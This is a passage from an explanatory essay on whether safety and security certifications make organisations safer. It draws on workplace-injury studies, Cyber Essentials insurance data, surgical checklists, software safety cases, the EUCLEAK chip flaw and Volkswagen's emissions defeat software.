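A genuine audit could have helped. SOC 2 has a criterion on managing suppliers, and a thorough auditor might have asked how outside tools got into the release process, or noticed credentials that never expired. Short-lived credentials would have given the attackers less time to use them, and pinning Trivy to a fixed version might have kept the malicious one out.

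But a company can have a sensible supplier policy, and an auditor can confirm that the company follows it, without either of them checking the version number of a free tool. An auditor would normally give a company credit for running a security scanner on every release, but here the attackers got in through the scanner, Trivy. They compromised it only five days before the malicious releases appeared, so no annual audit would have caught the compromise. Apostol similarly concludes in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* that standard compliance audits don't in themselves prevent malware from arriving through outside software. A genuine audit would probably have lowered the risk somewhat, but it might have made no difference.

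LiteLLM responded by replacing the affected credentials, pausing releases, changing parts of its release process and hiring the security firm Mandiant to investigate. Its chief executive, Dholakia, announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would recertify for both standards with Vanta, another compliance-software company, and find independent auditors. LiteLLM has since told customers in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that the SOC 2 report is ready.

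Customers should check which systems the new report covers and when the auditor tested them, two of the questions that Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* recommends asking. If the report leaves out the release process, or if the testing period ended before LiteLLM changed that process, it could be entirely accurate and still not show whether the company had fixed the weakness the attackers used.

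## Are certified organisations safer on average?

The breaches at Hannaford, Heartland, Target and LiteLLM don't show whether certified companies are harmed less often than others. Even if certification prevented nine breaches in ten, there would still be news reports of breaches at certified companies.

Researchers need records of harm for both certified and uncertified organisations to answer this, and few fields have them. Even with good records, a difference between the groups can have two causes. Certification may make organisations safer, or careful organisations may be more likely to seek it, which statisticians call a selection effect. A buyer choosing between two suppliers may not mind which it is, since the certified one is likely to be safer either way. The cause matters much more to a government considering whether to make certification compulsory, because if the whole difference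 is selection, forcing careless firms to get certified will not make them careful.

### Injuries at certified workplaces

The best evidence that certification helps comes from research on workplace safety. Viswanathan and colleagues studied American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, the basis of the current safety-management standard, ISO 45001. They combined certification records with injury figures that employers reported to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics between 1995 and 2016.

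Martin Cottam, who chairs the ISO committee on occupational health and safety, described an early version of the study in LRQA's *Organisational benefits of having a certified Occupational Health & Safety management system*. Ten certification bodies gave the researchers the name, address and certification date of every American site they had certified, just over 1,300 certifications. The Bureau's survey goes to nearly 230,000 workplaces a year, and private employers who receive it are legally required to respond. Many earlier studies had instead asked managers whether they thought their certificate had helped.

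Safer workplaces were more likely to seek the certificate. According to Cottam, each additional case of injury or illness lowered a workplace's odds of certifying within the next two years by 21%, and each additional case that led to lost working time lowered them by 36%. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified sites would therefore have made the standard look more effective than it was.

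The researchers used two techniques to separate the certificate's effect from this head start. They first matched each certified workplace with uncertified ones that, judging by their records, had been about as likely to seek certification. Then they compared how much each group had changed, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change at certified workplaces) − (change at matched workplaces).

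Suppose, with invented figures, that a certified factory goes from 10 injuries a year to 7 while a matched uncertified factory goes from 10 to 9. The estimated effect of certification is two fewer injuries a year, because the uncertified factory's decline suggests that one of the three avoided injuries would have been avoided anyway.

Viswanathan and colleagues estimated that certification reduced total injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%. If they are right, safer workplaces are more likely to get certified, and certification also makes them safer.

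The sample included only some of the 1,300 certifications. BSI, the British standards body, which sells certification, reported that the research focused on roughly 300 certified sites. The Bureau surveys only a sample of workplaces each year, so many of the others probably lacked usable records. BSI also described the research as conclusive proof, which is too strong, because matching can only account for things that appear in the data. If a new director replaces a factory's old machines and applies for the certificate in the same year, difference-in-differences will count the effect of the new machines as an effect of the certificate.

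The injury counts also come from the employers themselves. A company that has just won a safety certificate has some reason to leave out a doubtful case, but a working safety system should also record cases that previously went unrecorded. The first effect lowers the count and the second raises it, and it isn't clear which is larger. Cottam added that the evidence on the most severe injuries was imprecise, which limits what it can show about preventing deaths.

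A Danish study found no such improvement in severe accidents. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) used national registers for 2010 to 2018 to compare 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety systems with 12,297 similar ones that did not. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14% lower than the others' two years before certification, and it was 15% lower three years after. The researchers found no fall in the wider category of all reportable accidents either.

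Dyreborg and colleagues suggested that the early gap may exist because safer workplaces choose certification or because workplaces become safer while preparing for it. If preparation explains the gap, most of the improvement must have been in place two years before certification, which seems early for many firms. The first explanation looks simpler, though the study's abstract leaves both open.

The two studies may not contradict each other. One counted all recorded cases in the United States, and the other counted severe accidents in Denmark, where the rules on uncertified workplaces may differ. The Danish estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of values that fit the data) of 3% to 25% lower risk at the three-year mark. A further fall of a tenth after certification would have widened the gap from 14% to about 23%, which is inside that range. A further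 fall of a fifth, as large as the American one, would have widened it to about 31%, which is outside the range.

Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Cottam mentioned two smaller Spanish studies in which organisations that sought certification had worse accident rates than those that did not, perhaps because a bad record prompted them to act. Simply comparing certified and uncertified organisations in Spain would have made certification look useless or even harmful.

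Shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic, Ontario's workplace insurance board launched a voluntary programme to help firms build safety-management systems. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) compared 1,680 participating firms with similar non-participants over four years and found limited evidence of fewer injuries overall. With Covid-19 claims excluded, injuries that led to lost working time fell by 19% in manufacturing and by 8% at larger firms, relative to the comparison firms, but there was no clear reduction in healthcare, in construction or at smaller firms.

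Some of those favourable groups may have done well by chance, because researchers who divide a sample in enough ways will usually find a few that did. Firms that had progressed through the programme also had 9% fewer of these injuries, but firms that complete a voluntary programme are probably more committed than those that stall. Selection can therefore bias the comparison even in a study that carefully matched its participants at the start.

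### Insurance claims and Cyber Essentials

Good data on security breaches is harder to find because companies may not notice a breach or may prefer not to report it. The most quoted evidence on a security certificate comes from British insurance claims.

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme, launched in 2014, that covers five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, control over who has an account, defences against malicious software, and prompt security updates. Anne W, head of industry assurance at the National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* that the agency's forerunner chose these protections after investigating attacks on several large organisations, and that at least one of the five would have stopped each attack. The basic certificate rests on a self-assessment that an outside assessor reviews. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds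 independent tests of the organisation's systems.

The government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (Pye Tait Consulting, 2024) cites 2022 figures in which certified organisations made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims than holders of the same policy without the certificate. Anne W gave a later figure of 92%, which came from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies certification. A 2026 press release, the UK government's *Businesses urged to “lock the door” on cyber criminals*, attributed the 92% to "last year" and described it as "proving it works". The figure had been in print since November 2024, so it may not describe claims made in 2025.

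Insurance claims are better evidence than opinions because they reflect reported losses. Comparing holders of the same policy also removes some differences between certified and uncertified businesses. But the certificates were not assigned at random, and the published figures omit the number of policies and claims and are not adjusted for the size and type of business.

The groups might differ in ways that affect their claims. The free policy is available only to UK organisations with a turnover under £20 million, and it covers losses up to £25,000. Some of the organisations that Pye Tait Consulting interviewed already had larger policies elsewhere. A certified firm with two policies might never claim on the free one, whereas an uncertified firm might have sought cover because it expected trouble. Either would make certified firms look safer than they were.

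These differences would have to be very large to explain the whole result. With 92% fewer claims, certified firms make 8 for every 100 made by the same number of uncertified firms. If the certificate did nothing, uncertified firms would have to be about 12 times as likely to claim for other reasons, or five times as likely to produce the 80% figure. Carefulness and claiming habits could explain much of such a gap, but it would be surprising if they explained all of it.

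Studies have also examined the five protections directly. According to Pye Tait Consulting, the security researcher Jose Such and his colleagues examined 200 weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet. The protections dealt with 99% of them, and none were dealt with when the protections were absent. In a later study of 20 small and medium-sized companies, the protections fully dealt with 69% of 137 weaknesses and partly dealt with another 29%. These studies are better evidence for the protections than for the certificate, since a firm can install all five without applying for certification.

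Many certified firms think they would have adopted most of the same protections anyway. Pye Tait Consulting asked current and former certificate holders how fully they would have adopted each protection without the scheme, and the average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. The consultants warned that these firms may have been "more predisposed to being cyber secure" from the start, which would be a selection effect. They also warned that people may overestimate what they would have done, in which case the certificate achieved more than its holders realise.

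The evaluation's own surveys can't show which is right. They covered 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified, but the consultants could not match the two groups in detail. Both groups were about equally confident in their understanding of security. The consultants attributed this to overconfidence among the uncertified organisations. That is plausible, but the answers would look much the same if certification made no difference to understanding.

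Not every applicant is unusually careful. Thirty-five per cent of holders said they first got the certificate mainly because government contracts required it. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which follows the same medium and large organisations over several years, found that organisations were more likely to have improved their adherence to the five protections by the next interview if they had suffered a damaging incident. If such firms then became certified, they would bring a worse history into the certified group, as the Spanish firms did.

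A better test would compare incident reports at certified and uncertified organisations of the same size and trade, but the government doesn't have the data. When an MP asked how many organisations had reported incidents and how many had adopted the scheme beforehand, the minister Narayan (2025), in *Cybercrime*, replied that the government knew which organisations were certified but not whether they had reported an incident, and cited the 92% figure instead. There were 54,678 live certificates in October 2025, so linking the two sets of records would give buyers far more information than another survey.

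A more general certificate such as ISO 27001 doesn't guarantee the five basic protections that Cyber Essentials requires. Pye Tait Consulting found 53 organisations that held ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% of them said they met only some of the five. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported.

### Inspections chosen by lottery

Random assignment deals with selection bias more directly than matching. If a lottery decides which workplaces are inspected, careful and careless employers are equally likely to be drawn, so any later difference between the groups is probably due to the inspection.

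The way inspectors normally choose sites distorts simple comparisons between inspected workplaces and the rest. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that one American federal programme targeted workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. Comparing those sites with the rest would make it look as though inspections cause accidents.

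California's safety regulator, however, chose some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not chosen. Like the certification study, it compared changes over time in the two groups.

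Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees. The researchers detected no harm to the firms' sales, credit ratings, employment or survival. A small harm could have gone undetected, particularly with about 400 firms in each group, but the result is hard to reconcile with the complaint that inspections drive companies out of business.

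The 9% fall is less than half the 20% that Viswanathan and colleagues attributed to certification, but it is more credible because a lottery decided which workplaces were inspected. The larger figure does not show that certification works better than inspection, because the workplaces, years and methods differ. The inspected firms did not volunteer, and they did not hire the inspector, who was a public official with legal powers. Certified firms choose to be audited and hire an auditor who has no such powers. In Gujarat, a reform that stopped plants from choosing and paying their own auditors, among other changes, made the auditors' reports more truthful.

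The Californian inspections improved workplaces without sorting them, since the lottery would have picked a dangerous factory as readily as a safe one.

### The surgical checklist

A certificate usually combines a procedure with someone's statement that it was carried out. The surgical safety checklist makes it possible to study the effect of making that statement compulsory. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud in three stages: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. The items include confirming the patient's identity, checking that antibiotics were given in time and counting the sponges.

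Alex Haynes and his colleagues published the first large test of the surgical checklist in 2009. They followed about 3,700 patients at eight hospitals in eight countries before the hospitals adopted the checklist, and about 4,000 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. Each hospital had a local team that introduced the list, trained the staff and got feedback on what was going wrong. Observers also recorded whether surgical teams carried out six basic safety steps. Teams completed all six for about a third of patients before the change and a little over half afterwards.

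The study had no comparison group, so any other improvement at those hospitals that year would have been credited to the checklist. Staff may also take more care when they know they are being watched. Few people would expect a short list to halve surgical deaths everywhere, and the researchers could not fully explain why deaths halved in their eight hospitals.

A much larger test followed in Ontario, which required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. The hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation. In a 2014 paper, David Urbach and his colleagues compared the three months before each hospital adopted the checklist with the three months after, across 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 procedures. They found that the death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

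| | Haynes and colleagues, 2009 | Urbach and colleagues, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, chosen to take part | 101, under a provincial mandate |
| Introduction | Local teams, training, feedback | Left largely to each hospital |
| Evidence of use | Observers recorded six safety steps | Hospitals' own reports |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11% to 7% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

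Ontario's hospitals may have ticked the boxes without holding the conversations. Hospitals with training and observers completed all six steps for just over half their patients, so the near-perfect use that 101 hospitals reported within months of a mandate seems too high. But Urbach and colleagues did not watch any operations, and their data can't show how seriously the teams took the checklist.

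Ontario also had less room to improve. Its death rate before the checklist was already lower than the rate the eight hospitals reached afterwards, partly because the researchers included many low-risk procedures. Three months may also be too short for surgeons and nurses to change how they work together. The estimates are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the mandate may have done some good, but less than the first study had led people to hope. A hospital's report that it used the checklist was not good evidence that its patients were safer than before.

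### How much a pass is worth

Average safety among certified firms depends on who applies, how much they improve while preparing and how many unsafe ones the assessor turns away. An invented example isolates the assessor's part. Suppose that 100 firms apply for a security certificate, that 60 are secure, and that 95% of the secure firms pass. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a firm with a certificate is secure:

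P(secure | pass) = P(secure) × P(pass | secure) ÷ P(pass).

A lenient assessor might pass 57 of 60 secure firms and 32 of 40 insecure ones (80%). Of the 89 certified firms, 64% would be secure. A buyer picking at random from all 100 firms would have a 60% chance of getting a secure one, so choosing a certified firm would raise that chance by four percentage points.

A strict assessor passes only 20% of the insecure firms. The same 57 secure firms pass, but only 8 insecure ones do, so 88% of the certified firms (57 of 65) are secure. The increase comes entirely from the 24 additional insecure firms that failed.

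The share of applicants that are secure before assessment depends on which firms choose to apply. Suppose careless firms mostly don't apply, so that 80 of the 100 applicants are secure, and the assessor is the lenient one. Then 76 secure firms and 16 insecure ones pass, so 83% of the certified firms are secure (76 ÷ 92).

| Invented case | Secure applicants | Insecure applicants that pass | Certified firms that are secure |
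|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient assessor | 60% | 80% | 64% |
| Strict assessor | 60% | 20% | 88% |
| Lenient assessor, careful applicants | 80% | 80% | 83% |

If 80% of applicants are already secure and 83% of certified firms are secure, the assessor has added only three points, though a buyer who sees only the 83% might credit the assessor with more. The certificate is still a useful sign to that buyer, as it seems to have been in Denmark, provided careless firms don't apply. If large customers or the government start to require it, careless firms will apply too, and the certificate can lose most of its value even if nobody lowers the standard. If the share of secure applicants falls back to 60%, the share of secure firms among those certified by the same lenient assessor will again be 64%.

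Buyers can't usually observe how many insecure firms pass, but they can work out a minimum from the number of failures and an estimate of how many applicants were insecure. The lenient assessor in the first case failed 11 of the 100 firms. If a buyer has reason to think that about 40 of the firms were insecure, at least 29 of those must have passed, and more if any of the 11 that failed were secure. A pass is worth little when few unsafe candidates fail, and buyers can't judge this if the assessor won't disclose how many fail.

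## What better evidence do safety engineers ask for, and does it suffice?

A buyer who can't find out how many unsafe applicants an assessor passes can still ask what evidence the assessor used. Engineers who build software for aircraft, railways and power stations have argued for decades about which evidence to accept. Most of their standards describe how to develop software, so assessors collect a lot of process evidence. Critics want developers to show that the finished software is safe.

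### The dispute over levels

Many safety standards sort software into levels by how much harm its failure could do, and require stricter development methods at higher levels. IEC 61508, a general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four "safety integrity levels". DO-178C, the standard for software on airliners, has five, from E for software that can't affect safety to A for software whose failure could cause a crash.

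IEC 61508 also gives each level a target failure rate. For a system in constant use, level 1 means fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and level 4 means fewer than one in 100 million. Developers can rarely measure such rates, so they and their assessors usually assume that software has reached its target if the developers used the methods for its level.

McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety*, asked whether anybody had evidence that the risk falls as the level rises. If the stricter methods don't make failures rarer, a high level shows only that the developers did more work. McDermid, a computer scientist at the University of York, saw advantages in relying on evidence about the product instead, but did not think it would solve every problem. British safety law requires companies to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable, which means taking a further precaution unless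 its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. McDermid found that neither kind of evidence could readily show that a developer had met this requirement for software. One likely reason is that nobody can measure how much safer one more review or test makes a program.

The British software engineer Martyn Thomas wanted to abolish the levels altogether. In his conference talk *Issues in Safety Assurance* (2003), he cited a study of aircraft software written to the two highest levels, A and B. The researchers found one defect in every 6 to 60 lines of code written in C, and one in every 250 lines written in SPARK, a language designed to make errors easier to find. They judged that about 1% of the defects could affect safety. Level A software did not have significantly fewer defects than level B software.

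That last result is weaker evidence against the levels than it sounds, because A and B require almost the same work. It can't show whether level A software is better than level D software or software written to no standard. The defect counts are more troubling because they show that software could meet the requirements for the highest levels and still contain many errors.

Thomas also explained how the levels might do harm. Nobody can show that software meets the target failure rates, so developers concentrate on following the recommended methods, which an assessor can check. Power described audits having a similar effect on hospitals and universities.

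*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by the National Research Council, which advises the American government, similarly called claims of extraordinary dependability that rest on following a process "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible". The expert committee behind it still considered a rigorous process essential, because good records connect the evidence to the product. For example, they can show that the program running on an aircraft is the version the engineers tested.

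*A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) argues for direct evidence about the software because such evidence doesn't depend on whether the developers' practices work. A claim that software is safe because its developers followed good practices is only as credible as the practices themselves.

### Why testing can't reach the rarest failures

Defenders of process evidence can fairly reply that, for the most dangerous systems, nobody can run enough tests to show directly that failures are rare enough. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives one failure in a billion flying hours as an example of a target for aircraft flight control. Testing a single system to that standard would take roughly a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years.

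Suppose that software fails at a constant average rate of λ failures an hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 99% confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, testers need a run so long that software with that rate would have only a 1% chance of getting through it:

e^(−λT) = 0.01, so T = ln(100) ÷ λ ≈ 4.6 ÷ λ.

| Claim: no more than one failure in | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy running | Time with 1,000 copies |
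|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | 46,000 | 5 years | 2 days |
| 1 million hours | 4.6 million | 525 years | 6 months |
| 1 billion hours | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years | 525 years |

A single failure would restart the count, and so would almost any change to the software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from IEC 61508 that gives the same 4.6 billion hours for its highest level. Thomas thought even heroic amounts of testing were unlikely to support a claim stronger than the one in the first row.

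Fixing errors along the way does not shorten testing enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines models that predict a program's failure rate from how quickly testers find each successive bug. Butler and Finelli applied one model to data from an experimental program to estimate when the program would have only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The model predicted that testers would first have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

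Testing can be enough for a less demanding claim. The software-based reactor protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station had a target of no more than one failure in every 1,000 times it was needed. By the same formula, testers would need to run about 4,600 simulated emergencies in a row without a failure, which is laborious but possible.

Even a long run without failures can mislead, because the formula assumes a constant chance of failure. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020. The formula would then support a claim of no more than one failure in about 7,600 hours, but the program would fail the next day.

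For the rarest failures, engineers have to get their confidence partly from something other than tests. Software doesn't wear out, so its errors are there from the start, and a method that prevents errors or helps people find more of them must make the software better. This is the best argument for process evidence, and it supports the claim that carefully written software is safer than it would otherwise have been, but it doesn't show how safe the software is.

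### What the record of aircraft software shows

DO-178C makes the same distinction. According to the standard, developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate" for it, so engineers assessing the safety of the whole aircraft can't use level A as they would a pump's failure rate. The standard also offers no guidance on predicting software reliability, because the methods available when its committee wrote it "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

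Even so, aircraft software has an excellent record. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service when Daniels and Tudor wrote. In nearly 30 years under DO-178C and its predecessor, no aircraft had been lost on a passenger flight because its software failed to meet its requirements. *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (2019) cites an analysis of American aviation databases that suggests a failure rate below one in 10 million hours for software that could contribute to a catastrophe. It adds that such studies are hard to find.

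The National Research Council's committee thought the record was probably due in large part to the industry's safety culture, with its close attention to detail and strong aversion to risk. It suggested that DO-178B, the earlier version of the standard, might have helped mainly by encouraging that culture. If so, a company in another industry could copy the required documents without getting the same results.

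Developers who follow DO-178C also test the code itself and measure how much of it the tests exercise, so an assessor gets product evidence as well as process evidence. The record therefore can't show that process evidence alone would have been enough.

The claim about the record also excludes accidents in which the software did what its requirements specified but the requirements were unsafe. Daniels and Tudor put both 737 MAX crashes in this class, along with an Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. The A320's software blocked the brakes on the wings and the engines' reverse thrust until both main wheel struts registered the aircraft's weight, which delayed both on that landing.

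According to the National Research Council, coding errors that make software depart from its specification cause only a tiny proportion of software failures. Far more come from mistakes in working out what the software should do, and the next largest group comes from designs that people find hard to use. Most security flaws, however, are errors in code. If this is right, many dangerous mistakes happen before anyone writes a program, and tests that compare the program with its specification can't find them.

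The committee recommended treating people as part of the system. If an aircraft is safe only when its pilots respond in a particular way, the evidence should include an estimate of how likely they are to do so. Boeing needed such an estimate to support its assumption about how crews would respond to its software.

### How a safety case works

A safety case states a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The National Research Council recommended something very similar, which it called a dependability case. It wanted developers to carry the burden of proof, with software considered "guilty until proven innocent".

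An invented and much simplified safety case for a microwave oven might contain the following:

- **Claim:** the oven can't expose anyone to harmful microwaves while its door is open.
- **Argument:** electricity reaches the part that makes the microwaves only through two switches, and opening the door turns both off. If one sticks, the other still cuts the power.
- **Evidence:** the wiring diagram, the results of opening and closing the door 100,000 times, and measurements of leaking microwaves with each switch jammed in turn.

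The claim covers only one danger, and a full safety case would contain many such claims. It would also have to state its assumptions, for example that nobody has taken the oven apart and bypassed the switches.

In *Software Safety Arguments*, Weaver, McDermid and Kelly distinguish direct evidence from backing evidence. The leakage measurements are direct evidence, because they bear on the claim itself. Records showing that the tested ovens had the same parts as those on sale are backing evidence, because they show that the direct evidence is sound. Process evidence therefore still belongs in the safety case, but mostly as support. Weaver and colleagues also ask how much of the claim each piece of evidence covers. Two tests that each cover half of the possible faults might cover the same half.

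The argument can fail even when all the evidence is accurate. In the oven, both switches might depend on a single door catch. If the catch bent, it could hold both switches on while the door stood ajar. The wiring diagram would be correct and the switches would have passed every test, but the claim would be false.

The safety case's written argument relies on one switch working when the other fails, so a reviewer can ask whether anything could make both fail together, and she has a fair chance of spotting such a cause. A certificate stating that the factory has an approved quality system gives her no such claim to question. This is probably the main advantage of a safety case over a list of completed procedures.

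The design also affects how hard the claim is to support. The National Research Council advised developers to make a few small, simple components responsible for each critical property. The oven's switches cut the power directly, so the safety case doesn't have to cover the software that runs the clock and cooking programmes, as it would if that software controlled the power.

When a safety case must cover software, it normally combines tests with analysis. One form of analysis is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. A proof can cover every possible input, not only the ones tested. But it depends on assumptions about the hardware and the outside world, so the National Research Council would not accept software as dependable without extensive testing, even if it had been proved correct.

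Daniels and Tudor recommend using formal methods wherever practicable, and Tudor's company sells tools for the purpose. They describe a 2018 trial in which engineers looked for 48 errors planted in designs for car software. The engineers found all 48 whether they reviewed the designs by hand, used a standard tool or used the company's tool. The company's tool also revealed an error that nobody had planted, but its main advantage in this trial was speed, since it cut the time by 60% to 80%.

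### Leveson's objection and Haddon-Cave's reforms

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticised safety cases in a 2011 paper about their use in certification. She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret doubtful evidence in its favour, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She wanted engineers to look for ways a system could be unsafe.

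An engineer asked to show that the oven is safe might test the switches 100,000 times and stop there. An equally honest and skilled engineer asked to find a way for microwaves to escape through an open door would be more likely to examine the catch. The Nimrod safety case had the same problem on a much larger scale.

Leveson also complained that supporters had offered little evidence that safety cases work. McDermid had made the same complaint about development levels, and it applies equally to the approach he preferred. The National Research Council's committee admitted that it lacked good data on how well any development method worked. It recommended dependability cases on the basis of engineering judgement and their successful use elsewhere.

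People who collect process evidence may be just as sure that their system is safe as people who write safety arguments, so confirmation bias is not a reason to return to process evidence. A written argument at least lets someone else look for the flaw, but that person has to read it, and QinetiQ approved the Nimrod's safety case without doing so.

After investigating the Nimrod failure in detail, Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases. In his review he proposed renaming them "Risk Cases", to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. Under his six principles, a risk case should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents.

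Several of these principles address particular faults in the Nimrod safety case. "Home-grown" means that the people who operate and maintain a system should do much of the work on its safety case themselves, instead of routinely paying contractors to do it. Nimrod crews would have corrected the claim about the hot air duct. "Accessible" rules out keeping the only complete copy on a single terminal. A short document in plain language is also harder to approve without reading, and it makes a hazard with unfinished analysis easier to notice.

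The reforms would make a safety case easier to challenge, but they don't ensure that anybody challenges it. People who believe an aircraft is safe can argue so in a short, clear and accessible document. Answering Leveson's objection also requires giving somebody the job of finding what is wrong, with enough time and no reason to stay quiet. The reform of pollution audits in Gujarat suggests that this is possible.

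### A flaw that about 80 evaluations missed

Tests of the finished product can also fail to protect against a misleading certificate, even when expert laboratories carry them out. They should be the best protection if direct evidence is better than process evidence.

Under the Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating product security, the maker writes a document listing what the product should protect and against what kinds of attack. A licensed laboratory then examines the design, checks the maker's tests and looks for weaknesses itself, putting in more effort at higher levels of assurance. If the laboratory is satisfied, a national certification body reviews its work and issues a certificate. The certificate applies only to the protections listed in the maker's document, so a buyer needs to read the document too.

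Some of the most demanding evaluations cover secure elements, small chips that store secret keys and use them in calculations. They are in bank cards, electronic passports and the tokens that people use to log in to websites. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024), of the security company NinjaLab, reported a flaw in the code library that the German manufacturer Infineon supplies with its security chips. One step in producing a digital signature took varying amounts of time, which could reveal information about the secret key. Roche found that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest level.

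To exploit the flaw, an attacker needs specialist equipment and physical access to the chip for at least a few minutes, so nobody can do it over the internet. Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a widely used login token, and reported that every YubiKey 5 with firmware older than version 5.7 was vulnerable. A successful attacker could copy the token and return the original without the owner knowing, though for many accounts they would also need the password. Roche believed that the flaw affected every Infineon security chip that ran the library, but he had not tested passports, cryptocurrency wallets or cars.

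If each of the 80 evaluations had independently had a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it would have been 0.95^80, or about 1.7%. Either the chance in each evaluation was much lower than 5%, or the evaluations were not independent. Lack of independence seems likely to be at least part of the explanation, because laboratories use similar methods and a later evaluation can rely on an earlier one of the same component. If the first evaluators missed the flaw, later evaluators may have had little reason to check the same place again.

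Common Criteria evaluations may still be useful despite this case. Laboratories may have found many flaws that manufacturers fixed before the chips went on sale, but nobody reports those. A certificate at the highest level is good evidence that a chip resists the attacks the evaluators tried. It is weaker evidence about attacks they didn't think of, and a large number of certificates adds little if all the evaluators thought of the same attacks.

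### Cars that behaved differently in the test

A better test could have found the flaw in Infineon's chips, because they had the same flaw in the laboratory as in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars, however, were cleaner in the laboratory than on the road.

Governments limit new cars' emissions of nitrogen oxide, a pollutant that damages the lungs. In the official test, a technician ran the car on rollers in a laboratory and followed a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments measured the exhaust. This is the most direct kind of product evidence because it measures what the law limits. The fixed pattern made results from different cars comparable, but it also made the test easy to recognise.

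In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected emissions tests from signals such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and reduced them in ordinary driving, when the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. Volkswagen admitted installing it.

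Researchers at West Virginia University prompted the investigation by fitting portable instruments to diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads, where emissions were much higher than in laboratory tests. Their equipment was no more accurate than the laboratory's, but it measured cars in normal use.

Repeating the official test thousands of times would have made the certificate look stronger but provided almost no evidence about emissions on the road. A car with the software was about as likely to pass as a clean car, so the ratio in Bayes' rule was close to 1. The calculation of failure-free hours also fails here, because it assumes that a system behaves in use as it does in the test.

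Volkswagen's deception resembles PIP's. A test of the product exposed PIP's implants, but the official test did not expose Volkswagen's cars, because a product that contains software can behave differently when it is tested. Testers of such products need to vary the conditions, keep some of them secret and take measurements in ordinary use. The European Union later added road tests to its approval procedure for new cars. Engineers could also examine the software directly, although an engine controller's code is long and the manufacturer may not want to share it.

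### What both sides accept

The engineers in these disputes still disagree about whether and how to quantify software dependability. Daniels and Tudor don't think anyone can sensibly give most software a failure rate. Thomas wanted to keep target rates but make them less demanding, so that developers could support them with honest evidence. The National Research Council preferred claims that quantify dependability where possible. They agree much more closely about the kinds of evidence a developer should produce.

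The safety engineers discussed here all want direct evidence. Thomas wanted safety cases to require, by default, an independently reviewed proof or statistically valid testing. Developers could offer less, but they would have to say so openly, get the agreement of the main people affected and settle who would be liable for an accident. Daniels and Tudor, who defend DO-178C, also want evidence that the software is safe for its intended use before it enters service.

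Safety engineers also want somebody independent to challenge the evidence. The National Research Council specified a third party free from commercial pressure by the seller, for buyers who lack the time or expertise to judge for themselves. The Infineon evaluations suggest that independence from the seller isn't enough if every reviewer uses the same methods. Weaver and colleagues likewise prefer evidence that supports a conclusion in different ways.

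Finally, safety engineers want people to keep checking a system after it enters service. Thomas proposed that the operator should withdraw and reassess a system if early use contradicts an assumption in its safety case, for example if an emergency shutdown system is needed far more often than its designers expected. He thought the threat of withdrawal would keep the people who write safety cases honest.

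Flying the software in service can also supply the hours that tests can't. If 27,000 jets each flew 3,000 hours a year with the same software, they would accumulate 81 million hours a year. About seven months without a failure would support a claim of no more than one failure in 10 million hours. Supporting a claim of one in a billion would still take 57 years without a failure, and different aircraft actually run different software, which changes over time. Passengers would also bear the risk while the evidence accumulated.

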